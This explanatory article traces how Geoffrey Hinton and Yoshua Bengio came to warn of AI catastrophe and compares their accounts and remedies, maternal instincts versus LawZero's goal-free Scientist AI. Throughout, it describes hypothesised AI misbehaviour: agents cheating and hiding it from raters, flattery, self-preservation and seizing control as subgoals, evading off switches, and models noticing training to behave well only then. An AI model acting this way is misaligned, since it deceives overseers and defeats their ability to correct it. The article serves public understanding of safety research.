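# Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton: how two AI pioneers came to warn of catastrophic risk, and where they differ

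## How Hinton and Bengio changed their minds in 2023

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped create deep learning, in which artificial neural networks with many layers learn from data. Most of today's AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, depend on it. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI". In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both began to warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, a warning that LeCun rejects.

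Hinton, a British-Canadian who studied experimental psychology before he turned to AI, taught for most of his career at the University of Toronto and joined Google in 2013, when it bought his three-person company. He is best known for his work on how neural networks learn. A network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight, and what the network has learned is stored in these weights. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed how well a procedure called backpropagation could set them. Hinton explained the procedure in a talk at the EmTech Digital conference on 3 May 2023 (machine transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*), using a picture of a bird as his example. A network with random weights might put the chance that the picture shows a bird at 0.5. Backpropagation works back from the output, layer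 by layer, to find which way to nudge each weight so that the answer rises to 0.501. After enough nudges on enough pictures, the network can detect birds.

One of the first demonstrations was a tiny language model trained on 112 examples to predict the next symbol in a string. About ten years later, by Hinton's account, Bengio showed that a much larger version of nearly the same network worked on ordinary language. Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI research institute there. His later work on a technique called attention helped lead to the large language models behind ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. The two had first come into contact in the mid-1980s, when Hinton was an external reviewer of Bengio's master's thesis. Bengio recalled in a New Yorker profile of Hinton that Hinton wrote something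 like "This should not work" in his review, although the network in the thesis did work.

### Before 2023

Both men expected machines to match human intelligence eventually, but not soon. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) reports that Hinton saw himself as part of a project that might bear fruit a century later. In 2023 he gave the New York Times a shorter estimate, saying he used to think machines would need 30 to 50 years or more to reach that level. The two estimates need not conflict, since the first belongs to the decades when neural networks barely worked. Hinton supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2017, but he did not treat the research itself as a threat. When people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would quote Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atom bomb, on going ahead with what is "technically sweet",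 according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*.

Bengio had given more thought to AI's effects on society. He helped create the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and he publicly raised concerns about jobs, biased data and automated weapons. In 2019 he read a prepublication copy of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves if the machines' goals do not match human intentions. Bengio wrote in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that he followed the argument intellectually but kept "somehow looking the other way" and had not digested what it meant for his own career.

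He had sensible reasons for doing so. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, the systems in his laboratory were far less capable than a person, and he thought society would surely gain large benefits long before any danger arrived. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from current methods, so nobody could yet design safety mechanisms for it. That last point is a reasonable argument for waiting, but it fails if current methods turn out to lead to human-level AI.

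### Hinton's turn

Hinton traced his change of mind to his attempt to make AI use less energy, according to *Rage Against the Machine*, a late 2023 profile in Toronto Life. A human brain runs on 12 watts by the magazine's figure, or 30 by Hinton's, while the computers that train a large language model draw on the order of a million. During his last years at Google, he worked on hardware closer to the brain. The weights would be physical properties of the chip, as they are of the connections between neurons, rather than numbers stored in memory. Nobody could copy them to another chip, so each machine would have to "go to school", and its knowledge would be lost when it stopped working. Hinton called this mortal computing.

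Hinton's system could do less the more it resembled a brain. It used little power, but it transferred what it had learned slowly, as a human teacher does. Hinton took this as evidence about brains. For about fifty years he had assumed that the brain had the better method and that computer models would improve as they became more like it. He told the Guardian, in an interview that Technology Times reprinted, that he had tried to think how a brain could run the algorithm behind the large models and had "decided that maybe it can't".

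Language models pushed Hinton the same way. At EmTech he said that such a model has about a trillion connections and a human brain about 100 trillion, yet GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably knew a thousand times as much as any one person. If so, backpropagation packs knowledge into connections far better than whatever procedure the brain uses. GPT-4's reasoning struck him too. He had told it that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised him to paint the blue rooms yellow. Another time, he typed in his own joke, "Fox News is an oxy moron", and ChatGPT explained the pun, including the allusion to the drug OxyContin, which depends on the space before "moron".

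This evidence is uneven. The factor of a thousand is an impression, and Hinton elsewhere said hundreds. The paint puzzle and the joke are single cases that he remembered because they surprised him. But he had spent decades watching neural networks fail at such things, so his surprise counts for more than a newcomer's would.

Hinton therefore changed his forecast, telling the Guardian that he now expected the crunch in five to 20 years, though he would not rule out a year or two, or a hundred. On 2 May he told the BBC, in an interview reported by Fortune (2023), that he thought AI systems had not yet overtaken people but soon might.

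The New York Times reported Hinton's departure from Google on 1 May 2023. He said he left partly because, at 75, he forgot things when he programmed. He also wanted to speak about the dangers without considering how every sentence would affect Google's business, and he believed his praise of the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly, would be more credible from outside. A younger professor he admired had also urged him to speak out because people were "blind to this danger". He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had not slept properly for months. Reports that he regretted his life's work annoyed him. At EmTech he said that a reporter had pressed him into admitting "slight regrets", and that the research had been perfectly reasonable when he did it.

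### Why digital intelligence may be the better kind

Hinton set out his argument in a Cambridge lecture on 25 May, "Two Paths to Intelligence". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the organisers, published his abstract in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). The paths are two ways to build a machine that learns.

On the digital path, engineers make chips so precise that the same program gives the same result on any of them. These chips are expensive to make and use a lot of energy, but the weights of a trained network work on any suitable machine, so the model can still be used after the original hardware is gone. On the analog path, the computation depends on the quirks of each piece of hardware. Analog hardware is cheap to make and uses little energy, but the weights are useless on any other piece of hardware. Brains are on the analog path, since no two have the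 same wiring.

The advantage of the digital path appears when many copies learn at once. Take n identical copies of a model, all with the same weights w, and give each a different batch of data. Each copy works out the change to its weights that its own data call for: Δ₁ for the first copy, Δ₂ for the second, and so on. The copies then exchange these changes, and every one of them moves to the same new weights:

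w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

The copies are still identical, so they can repeat the process. With 10,000 copies, the number Hinton usually uses, each benefits from 10,000 times as much data as it could have gone through alone. The averaging makes sense only because the copies match, so a change that suits one connection in one copy suits the same connection in all the others. The connections in two human brains don't correspond in this way.

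People have to teach instead. The teacher talks, and pupils adjust their own brains until they produce similar answers. Bengio puts the capacity of spoken language at 39 bits a second. At that rate, reading out a trillion weights of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years. The comparison somewhat overstates the machine's advantage, because nobody needs to recite a whole brain. A sentence can convey the result of a lifetime's work, which a count of bits does not capture. But each listener has to make sense of the sentence separately, and most of what an expert knows is never put into words.

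Hinton illustrates the consequence with two doctors, one who has seen a thousand patients and another who has seen 100 million. The second will have noticed patterns, especially in rare diseases, that the first could not have found however clever he was.

Developers already train large networks in this way, on many processors in parallel, as Bengio pointed out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a post of 22 May 2023. It is less certain how far the argument extends. It describes training, and the models of 2023 were trained once and then released, while a brain learns continuously. Extra copies also help only as long as there is new data for them to learn from. When an audience member at EmTech asked whether data might run out, Hinton called that possibility "a ray of hope" but thought that video held plenty more.

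Another, older objection is that people need far fewer examples than machines do. Hinton answered it by comparing a person with a model that has already had its general training, which can learn a new task from a few examples. This seems fair up to a point, since an adult also brings years of experience to a new task. But it leaves out the general training itself, which takes far more language than a child needs to learn to speak.

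### From fast learning to danger

If Hinton is right about all of this, digital systems may come to know more than people and perhaps to think better, but we cannot infer from this what they would want. Will Douglas Heaven, the editor who interviewed Hinton at EmTech, made this point to him, and Hinton called it "a very good point". Evolution gave people goals they cannot switch off, such as avoiding injury and finding food. Digital systems did not evolve and have no such goals.

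Hinton therefore needs a second argument. He argues that people will give AI systems goals and, to make the systems effective, let them choose subgoals, which are aims a system adopts because they help with the goal it was given. He compares this with a general who orders soldiers to defeat the enemy without telling them where to point each gun. Because more control helps with almost any goal, he says, a capable system will tend to seek control. Whether that is true depends on how people build agents, AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction, and not on how copies share their weights. Someone could accept everything in the Cambridge lecture and still reject this second argument, as LeCun more or less does.

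In his post of 22 May, Bengio separates the steps more carefully. He starts from two hypotheses. The first is that machines can have human-level intelligence, because brains are themselves biological machines. The second is that a computer with human-level learning ability would generally surpass people because of its technological advantages. From these he concludes only that someone could build a superintelligent system with goals of its own. He calls such a system "potentially rogue" if its goals do not strictly include the well-being of humanity. He grants that it would not necessarily cause harm, but replies that nobody yet knows how to align such a system well enough, and that a large difference in power could magnify a small error in its goals.

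As that reply shows, the digital argument gives a reason to think that people might not be able to outwit a system whose aims conflicted with theirs, but no reason to expect hostility. Even the conclusion about outwitting assumes that people would not by then have enough help from other capable AI systems.

### Bengio's turn

Bengio first reacted to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, by looking for its failures. He found that it gave incoherent answers in odd cases, which suggested that it was still far from "system 2" reasoning, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought as opposed to quick intuition. He had spent almost a decade trying to bring such reasoning into deep learning.

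Within a month or two, ChatGPT's successes impressed Bengio more than its failures. It had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected, and it could usually at least appear to reason. GPT-4 then showed visible progress on system 2 (deliberate) reasoning. This progress unsettled him because so little seemed to lie behind it. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had kept the same basic design but used more computing power, trained for longer, and perhaps found more or better data. Several papers, some of them his own, had argued that deliberate reasoning needed ingredients that these models lacked, and he had been working for over two years on a new training method that might supply them.

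So the gap was closing from one side without any new idea, and Bengio thought he might have a new idea for the other. His estimate for human-level AI fell from decades or centuries to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence, and he wondered what would follow if it took five years or less. In written testimony to the US Senate in July, Bengio (2023) gave a similar estimate of within two decades and possibly within a few years. Such a forecast is hard for an outsider to check because it rests on a specialist's sense of how far his field still had to go, and partly on his own unfinished research.

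The shorter timescale made him reconsider dangers he had thought were distant. He saw that a malicious user could repurpose a harmless-looking model with almost no effort. The program AutoGPT had shown how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on the internet. He began to read the literature on AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, while the field, "myself included until now", raced to build one.

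Much of Bengio's August essay is about why this was so hard to accept. Researchers want to believe that their work does good, he wrote, and it is painful to think that they may have contributed to something greatly destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments. He thought constantly about his 20-month-old grandchild, and some days he wished he could brush the whole subject away and be as he was before 2023. To his credit, he acknowledged that biases were probably still affecting his own thinking, including his new opinions. Motives may explain why researchers were slow to see a danger, but they could as easily explain why some have come to see too much of one, so the case for concern has to rest on evidence about the machines.

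The essay also disputes a BBC headline of 31 May 2023 that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Pringle (2023), in *One of A.I.’s 3 ‘godfathers’ says he has regrets*, quotes him from the BBC interview: "You could say I feel lost. But you have to keep going". Bengio denied having said this to the BBC or anyone else. According to the essay, he said the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing good. Pringle also quotes that sentence, directly before the disputed one. Because the two accounts conflict, it is safest to rely only on what Bengio confirmed, that he was changing his mind about whether his work matched his values.

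### The two routes compared

Hinton changed his mind mainly because of how machines learn. He compared two kinds of hardware, found the digital kind better at acquiring and sharing knowledge, and concluded that machines could become much more capable than people. Bengio was persuaded by progress in reasoning, where he saw one particular obstacle shrink and concluded that machines could soon match people. Both gave a forecast of five to 20 years, but Bengio attached 90% confidence to that range, while Hinton said that anyone confident in this situation was crazy.

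Bengio still had to explain what would happen once machines matched human intelligence, and here he credited Hinton. He wrote that the principles behind human-level intelligence, run on digital hardware, would automatically produce superhuman systems, a point "nicely explained" in Hinton's Cambridge lecture. The dates suggest that he did not learn it there, since he had published the same argument as the second hypothesis of his own post three days before the lecture. The words "nicely explained" also fit an argument he already knew. He may have picked it up from Hinton's interviews earlier that month or reached it himself.

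Their jobs also affected how freely they could speak. Bengio was the only one of the three prizewinners who had not taken a job with a large technology company, although he had advised Microsoft and worked with IBM. In March 2023 he could sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, while Hinton, by his own account, did not want to criticise Google or other companies before he had resigned. When CBS News asked Hinton that month how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he replied, "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Two months later, having left Google, he was saying much more about the risk.

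Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, criticized Hinton for not speaking up during his decade in a position of power, even after the company forced out her colleague Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models. She said he was now skipping over discrimination and abuse that were already hurting people "to worry about something farther off". Hinton responded to such criticism in the Guardian, saying that it might be better not to distract from those harms, but that silence about the larger danger could help bring it about.

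Mitchell's complaint appeared in *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*, an Associated Press report from the day of the EmTech talk. Bengio told the AP that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, but that announcing "We're doomed" would not help. He thought they differed mainly in temperament, calling Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself "more on the optimistic side".

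Temperament was probably not the only reason Bengio was more hopeful than Hinton. Bengio told the agency that his main concern was that people might use the new models to spread disinformation, launch cyberattacks and destabilise democracies. Hinton had just told the EmTech audience that he was sounding the alarm about machines taking control. Governments can provide much of the remedy for misuse, so Bengio had more reason for hope than Hinton, who was "not sure there is a solution". By August Bengio was also worried about loss of control, and called the possibilities "truly horrible" to entertain.

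## How their fears and remedies differ

In 2023 Bengio worried most about human misuse of AI, but by the autumn of 2026 his main worry was the same as Hinton's. He told the news agency AFP that the central threat was AI agents acting on their own (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). The two men still explain this threat differently, and the machines they would build in response are close to opposites.

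### Two accounts of what goes wrong

Hinton argues that an AI system could endanger people even if nobody means harm and its goal is harmless. In an interview with the Atlantic, which Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he imagined someone telling an AI system to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way to do this is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that the person wanted a better world for people to live in and so probably didn't want them gone.

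A more intelligent system would avoid the crude misreading in the example, but Hinton thinks the danger would remain because a system can understand what people want without caring about it. He said present systems are mainly concerned with achieving "whatever goal you give them". In his view, an agent would protect itself to finish its task, and one much smarter than people would often take control from them because "that's the way to get stuff done". Even a very benevolent superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, would push people aside when its mission required it.

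Bengio starts a step earlier, with how companies train their models. In a post of 11 September 2026, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he describes two stages. A model first learns to imitate human writing. The people who wrote it were pursuing goals, so the patterns it learns carry those goals too. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Part of this training rewards whatever human raters approve of, and raters can judge only what they notice. An agent that cheats and hides it well earns the same reward as one that does the work honestly, so the training reinforces the cheating. Flattery is a mild example that most users have seen. Text that tells people what they want to hear often scores better than text that is true.

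Bengio also includes Hinton's subgoals in his account, calling them instrumental goals. He adds that imitating human writing may reinforce them, because that writing is full of self-preservation and the wish for control. He explains that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism and imply nothing about consciousness. He rightly calls his explanations hypotheses, since the same misbehaviour could come from imitation, reward or both. But researchers can test them by changing what they reward and seeing whether the cheating changes, whereas predictions about what a superintelligence would do with carbon dioxide are harder to test.

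This difference affects the remedy. If the problem is that capable agents care about their task and not about people, the natural solution is to make them care about people, but one can try to train a machine that has no aims if the training method causes the problem.

### How likely, and how bad

Hinton estimates that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of ending humanity within decades. On a New York Times podcast in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the figure "not grounded on science" and said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, he said nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

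Huang has a point about the number. There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate the risk, so 10% to 20% reflects how worried one well-informed person is. The bus comparison does not support that estimate, because it assumes the 10%. It does show that the decision hardly depends on the exact figure, since most people would also refuse a bus with a 2% chance of crashing. To answer Hinton, Huang would have to argue that the chance is tiny, and he would need grounds for that too. The comparison is also weaker because a passenger can easily wait for the next bus, whereas doing without advanced AI would mean giving up benefits that Hinton himself expects, such as new medical treatments.

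In Bengio's main paper on the subject, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he, Cohen and colleagues describe a risk of extreme severity and unknown likelihood. They cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, but they give no estimate of their own. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate such a risk carefully before taking it and should not run experiments that might end in catastrophe.

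This avoids Huang's objection but raises another. Precaution needs some threshold of plausibility, or it would forbid anything for which somebody can imagine a disaster. Bengio and his co-authors seem to accept this, since they also call the likelihood "non-negligible", which is a rough estimate in words. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio's open letter of 8 October, contains a stricter line: "No level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". The line appears in a passage that quotes at least partly from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Taken literally, it would rule out Bengio's own project, which aims to make the risk very small but cannot make it zero.

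Both men also fear what people will do with AI, but they give it different weight. Hinton mentions that someone like Vladimir Putin could give an AI system a nefarious goal, then turns to what could go wrong without a bad actor. Bengio spends more time on damage short of extinction. He told AFP that agents might learn to form personal connections with people and persuade them to act against the common interest, with sweeping consequences for democracies. He called the destruction of humanity "an extreme" but said that shutting down a banking system would still be very serious.

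Bengio also worries more than Hinton about concentrated power. The 2025 paper lists the desire for power among the possible motives for building superintelligent agents, and he told AFP that he wanted a world closer to "values of power sharing". Hinton told the Atlantic that regulation was not meant to stop people getting rich from AI.

Bengio argues that human labour offers some protection against a rogue AI, because a system that still needs people to run power stations and factories cannot safely get rid of them. That protection weakens as robots improve. He told AFP that AI "might not even need human beings anymore" to get things done in the physical world. Hinton's argument about subgoals does not involve job losses.

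### Hinton's remedy: an AI that cares

Hinton told the Ai4 conference that he doubted technology companies could keep people dominant over their AI systems, as they hope to, and he suggested giving the systems "maternal instincts" instead, according to Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (2026). He compares AI today to a tiger cub, which is easy to handle until it grows too strong for its owner. He sees the same weakness in locks and off switches, because people must design them and a system much smarter than people would look for ways around them.

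Hinton would have developers stop aiming for an obedient assistant and instead build something like a mother caring for a helpless infant, as ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports from the Starmus science festival in Tenerife in October 2026. A baby cannot force its far more capable mother to do anything, but it survives because she wants it to be safe.

If this worked, people would be safe but not in charge, like babies in a household. Bengio does not make this large concession. He wrote in October that he had never been more confident of a path to AI "that remains under human control".

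Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years, but nobody knows how to put a lasting concern for people into a network's weights. Developers can reward caring behaviour, but on Bengio's account of training this may produce a system that is good at seeming to care. Cognitive scientists also disagree about whether a maternal instinct makes sense for AI. When Hinton called for one at a New York summit in the spring of 2026, they argued over whether AI is a new kind of entity or only a tool for prediction, according to TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026).

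According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), Hinton himself questioned at Starmus whether a protective drive would last in systems that surpass human abilities and can change their own code. One reply is that a system that truly cared about people would not want to remove that care, just as a loving parent would refuse a pill that ended their love. The subgoal argument supports this reply, because protecting one's present goal helps achieve it. But the reply holds only if developers get the care right the first time, and even then a rewrite could weaken it by accident.

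Bengio and his co-authors had touched on the general idea in 2025, before Hinton made his proposal. They wrote that some people believe future AI will be benevolent, as most humans are, and that this would be desirable, but that it is not clear how to achieve it with current training techniques. The passage does not mention Hinton, but it is the closest Bengio has come to judging Hinton's remedy, and the objection is the same, that there is no known method.

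### Bengio's remedy: an AI without goals

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio questions whether it is still wise to model AI on human intelligence, including the capacity to pursue goals, when people are also biased and deceitful. He notes that AI research, including his own, has long done this. LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define an agent by its goals, means of action and intelligence, and propose restricting the first two while letting intelligence grow.

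The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that might explain the data and gives each a weight, which is the probability that the theory is true in the light of the data. An inference machine then answers questions. It works out what each theory implies and averages the results by weight:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

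Here is an invented example. An AI agent proposes to release a microbe that eats spilled oil, and its operators ask Scientist AI for the chance of serious harm. Under theory A, which has a weight of 0.9, the microbe dies when the oil is gone, and the chance of harm is 0.1%. Under theory B, which has a weight of 0.1, it survives and spreads, and the chance is 20%. The average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 0.09% + 2% = 2.09%

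or about 2.1%. If the operators have set a limit of 1%, the system blocks the release. Had they consulted only the likeliest theory, they would have seen a risk of 0.1% and gone ahead. Nearly all the risk comes from a theory that is probably false, which is why Bengio wants the machine to keep such theories in the sum.

The method fails if theory B is left out of the sum. No computer can go through every possible theory, so *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that takes a sample. A neural network called the Predictor estimates probabilities, either at once or by averaging over a few explanatory statements suggested by another component, the Explainer. If the Explainer did not suggest that the microbe might spread, the estimate would drop to 0.1% and the release would go ahead. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge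 that their theorems do not settle whether the available data are enough to recognise every relevant hazard.

LawZero has two training rules meant to keep the Predictor from developing goals. First, it would record most text as a fact about who said what, so that "X is true" becomes "someone wrote that X is true". The Predictor then has to explain why people write such things, and is not rewarded for imitating them. Second, training must never reward the Predictor for what happens as a result of its answers, because it could then be right by influencing events without understanding them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

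The same article shows how the system would check its own answers. A user asks whether certain steps would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the surrounding software has the Predictor estimate how much the release would raise the risk of harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too high, say 30%, the user gets no prediction.

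LawZero's main result of 2026 is a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, one whose answers would lead to serious harm even with this check in place. In simplified form it reads

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, R is the share of dangerous ones in the group where that share is largest. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. With invented numbers, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The argument is that R should be tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that fit together, which few random networks would give, and that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harm.

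The paper proves the inequality under stated assumptions, but offers only plausibility arguments that R and C are small. It also specifies what the sorting of text must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. The result is best seen as a careful case for a design that engineers have not yet shown will work at scale. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the case is not an absolute guarantee and proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

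LawZero has already run an experiment that concerns the danger more than the remedy. Its researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models processed one sentence in a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. According to LawZero, the models often answered with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one that developers have used when training models and another that they sometimes apply when models are in use. A model might therefore be able to notice when it is being trained and behave well only then, although the experiment did not show any model doing so.

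### Can it stay harmless?

One objection to Scientist AI is that anyone could turn it into an agent without changing the system itself. A user could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and ask again. Similarly, a program that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays the moves it rates highest. This raises doubts about how much safer a non-agentic AI would be.

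Bengio and his co-authors raised this problem themselves in 2025 and answered that guardrails, security around the system and the law must prevent such use. That is reasonable, but it means the design cannot prevent misuse by itself. The design addresses the narrower danger of a machine that develops hidden goals nobody gave it. LawZero is also researching agents built on top of the Predictor, with the goal-seeking in separate code that people can inspect. Its 2026 safety case does not cover these agents.

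A second worry is that rivals will build ordinary agents anyway, because agents are useful and profitable. Bengio answers that Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents, estimating the harm each proposed action might do and blocking the risky ones. He also argues that if people could get many of AI's benefits without agents, governments might find it easier to agree on limits, which the 2025 paper treats as the only way out of the race. Both answers depend on companies installing the guardrail or governments compelling them to. Hinton directed his doubt about human dominance at the companies, not at LawZero, but it also applies here because a guardrail has to recognise harm in the plans of an agent that may be more capable than the guardrail.

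Money is less of an obstacle for LawZero than it was. It began with $30 million from donors, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 Canada and Germany named its work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September the two countries committed up to C$300 million (about US$216 million), according to LawZero (2026), though some news reports omit "up to". Nvidia gave computing resources in July, two months before Huang dismissed Hinton's predictions (LawZero, 2026, announced the contribution). Bengio wrote in October that he had a plan to secure billions more.

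### What they want governments and researchers to do

Hinton spoke on 16 September 2026 at a private US Senate briefing on the dangers of AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders convened for members of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the other speakers as Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July attack on Hugging Face. No one from the leading AI companies was due to speak. Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

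Hinton told the Atlantic that comparing AI with medicines was one argument that resonated with the senators. A drug company has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a product is safe before selling it, and Hinton wants independent evaluators to test AI models similarly. He welcomed the companies' own calls for a slowdown as better than nothing, but said they were not enough. He said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

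These two comparisons are hard to reconcile. Drug approval is a strong brake because it keeps a product off the market until there is enough evidence to approve it. The steering wheel comparison may better persuade people who fear for innovation, but the drug comparison describes more exactly what he is asking for. Even drug-style approval might not be enough, since a drug does not harm the public while it is still in a laboratory, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

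An interviewer for the World Economic Forum reminded Bengio that he had compared AI development to driving up a mountain road in fog in the hope of a prize at the top. Bengio says that society needs time, much as a driver in fog needs to slow down. He calls AI an international challenge, "a bit like nuclear weapons", and wants institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards to govern it. Unlike Hinton's drug regulator, which could begin in one country, Bengio's plan depends on rivals agreeing.

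His own historical example shows how hard that is. In the October letter, he recalls that the United States offered in 1946 to place the atomic bomb under international control, and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. AI may be even harder to police. Inspectors can look for uranium, but anyone who has a trained model's weights can copy them. The data centres needed to train the largest models, however, are difficult to hide.

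Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, so he also appeals to the people building the systems. He writes in the letter that anyone who puts safety first should leave the companies developing the most advanced models. He thinks their safety work is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of shipping the next model. He rejects the argument that America must win the race against China, and each company's belief that it alone can be trusted to win. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic weeks earlier, on colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept their heads down. Bengio recognises the temptation to do the same from his own years before 2023.

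The argument against leaving is that the companies would keep building with fewer cautious employees. Bengio partly concedes this, since he accepts that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in the outcome, because LawZero is looking for staff. His advice makes most sense for employees with little say over what their company releases. It is much less clear that leaving would make anyone safer when the employee could delay a dangerous model.

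## What they have signed and said together

Although they disagree about remedies, Bengio and Hinton have both put their names to at least nine public texts since 2023. Before the first of these, Bengio signed a letter that Hinton did not.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public and verifiable pause that covered every key actor, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would then audit. Bengio is listed first among the prominent signatories. He said in Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems* that he probably would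 not have signed a year earlier, but that an "unexpected acceleration" had changed his opinion.

Hinton told CNN that he had not signed because people in China would not stop if people in America did. "It's very hard to verify whether people are doing it," he added (BigDATAwire, 2023). He shared the signatories' fear but told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic" (Carrier Management, 2023). He was also still holding back in March because of his job at Google.

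The signatories had partly anticipated Hinton's objection by asking for a verifiable pause that included everyone. But their letter contains no method of verification, so the objection stands. In a tweet of 5 May, Hinton offered an alternative, that people should continue to develop AI but "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe" (quoted in Daniel, 2023, *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*).

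### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its whole content is that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list of signatories, just above the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work the March letter would have interrupted. Sam Altman of OpenAI had complained that the earlier letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Fortune (2023) observed that the new statement resolved this by leaving out the pause. No leader of Meta, LeCun's employer, had signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

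The organisers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice their worst fears and see how many others shared them. A sentence without remedies suited that purpose, since each added measure would have lost them signatures. Bengio's own proposals at the time went much further. He wanted to forbid AI systems from pursuing goals in the real world for the time being, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. That rule would have stopped the development of AI agents, which several other signatories later sold.

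### The paper in Science

Hinton, Bengio and 22 other experts released a much fuller text on 24 October 2023, according to the University of Toronto. *Science* published the final version, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in May 2024. It describes both the danger and a programme for dealing with it. Its 25 authors include Stuart Russell, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Because Bengio and Hinton are the first two authors, the paper is better evidence of their shared views than any letter they merely signed.

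The authors begin with the speed of progress. Investment in training the leading models was tripling every year, while chips became 1.4 times more cost-effective and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. The authors do not multiply these figures, but if all the extra money went on computing, the combined effect would be

3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5

or roughly ten times as much effective computing power each year for the largest training runs. By contrast, only an estimated 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. The authors did not claim to know how fast AI would advance, but they wanted society to prepare for systems that could outperform people in many critical areas within the current decade or the next.

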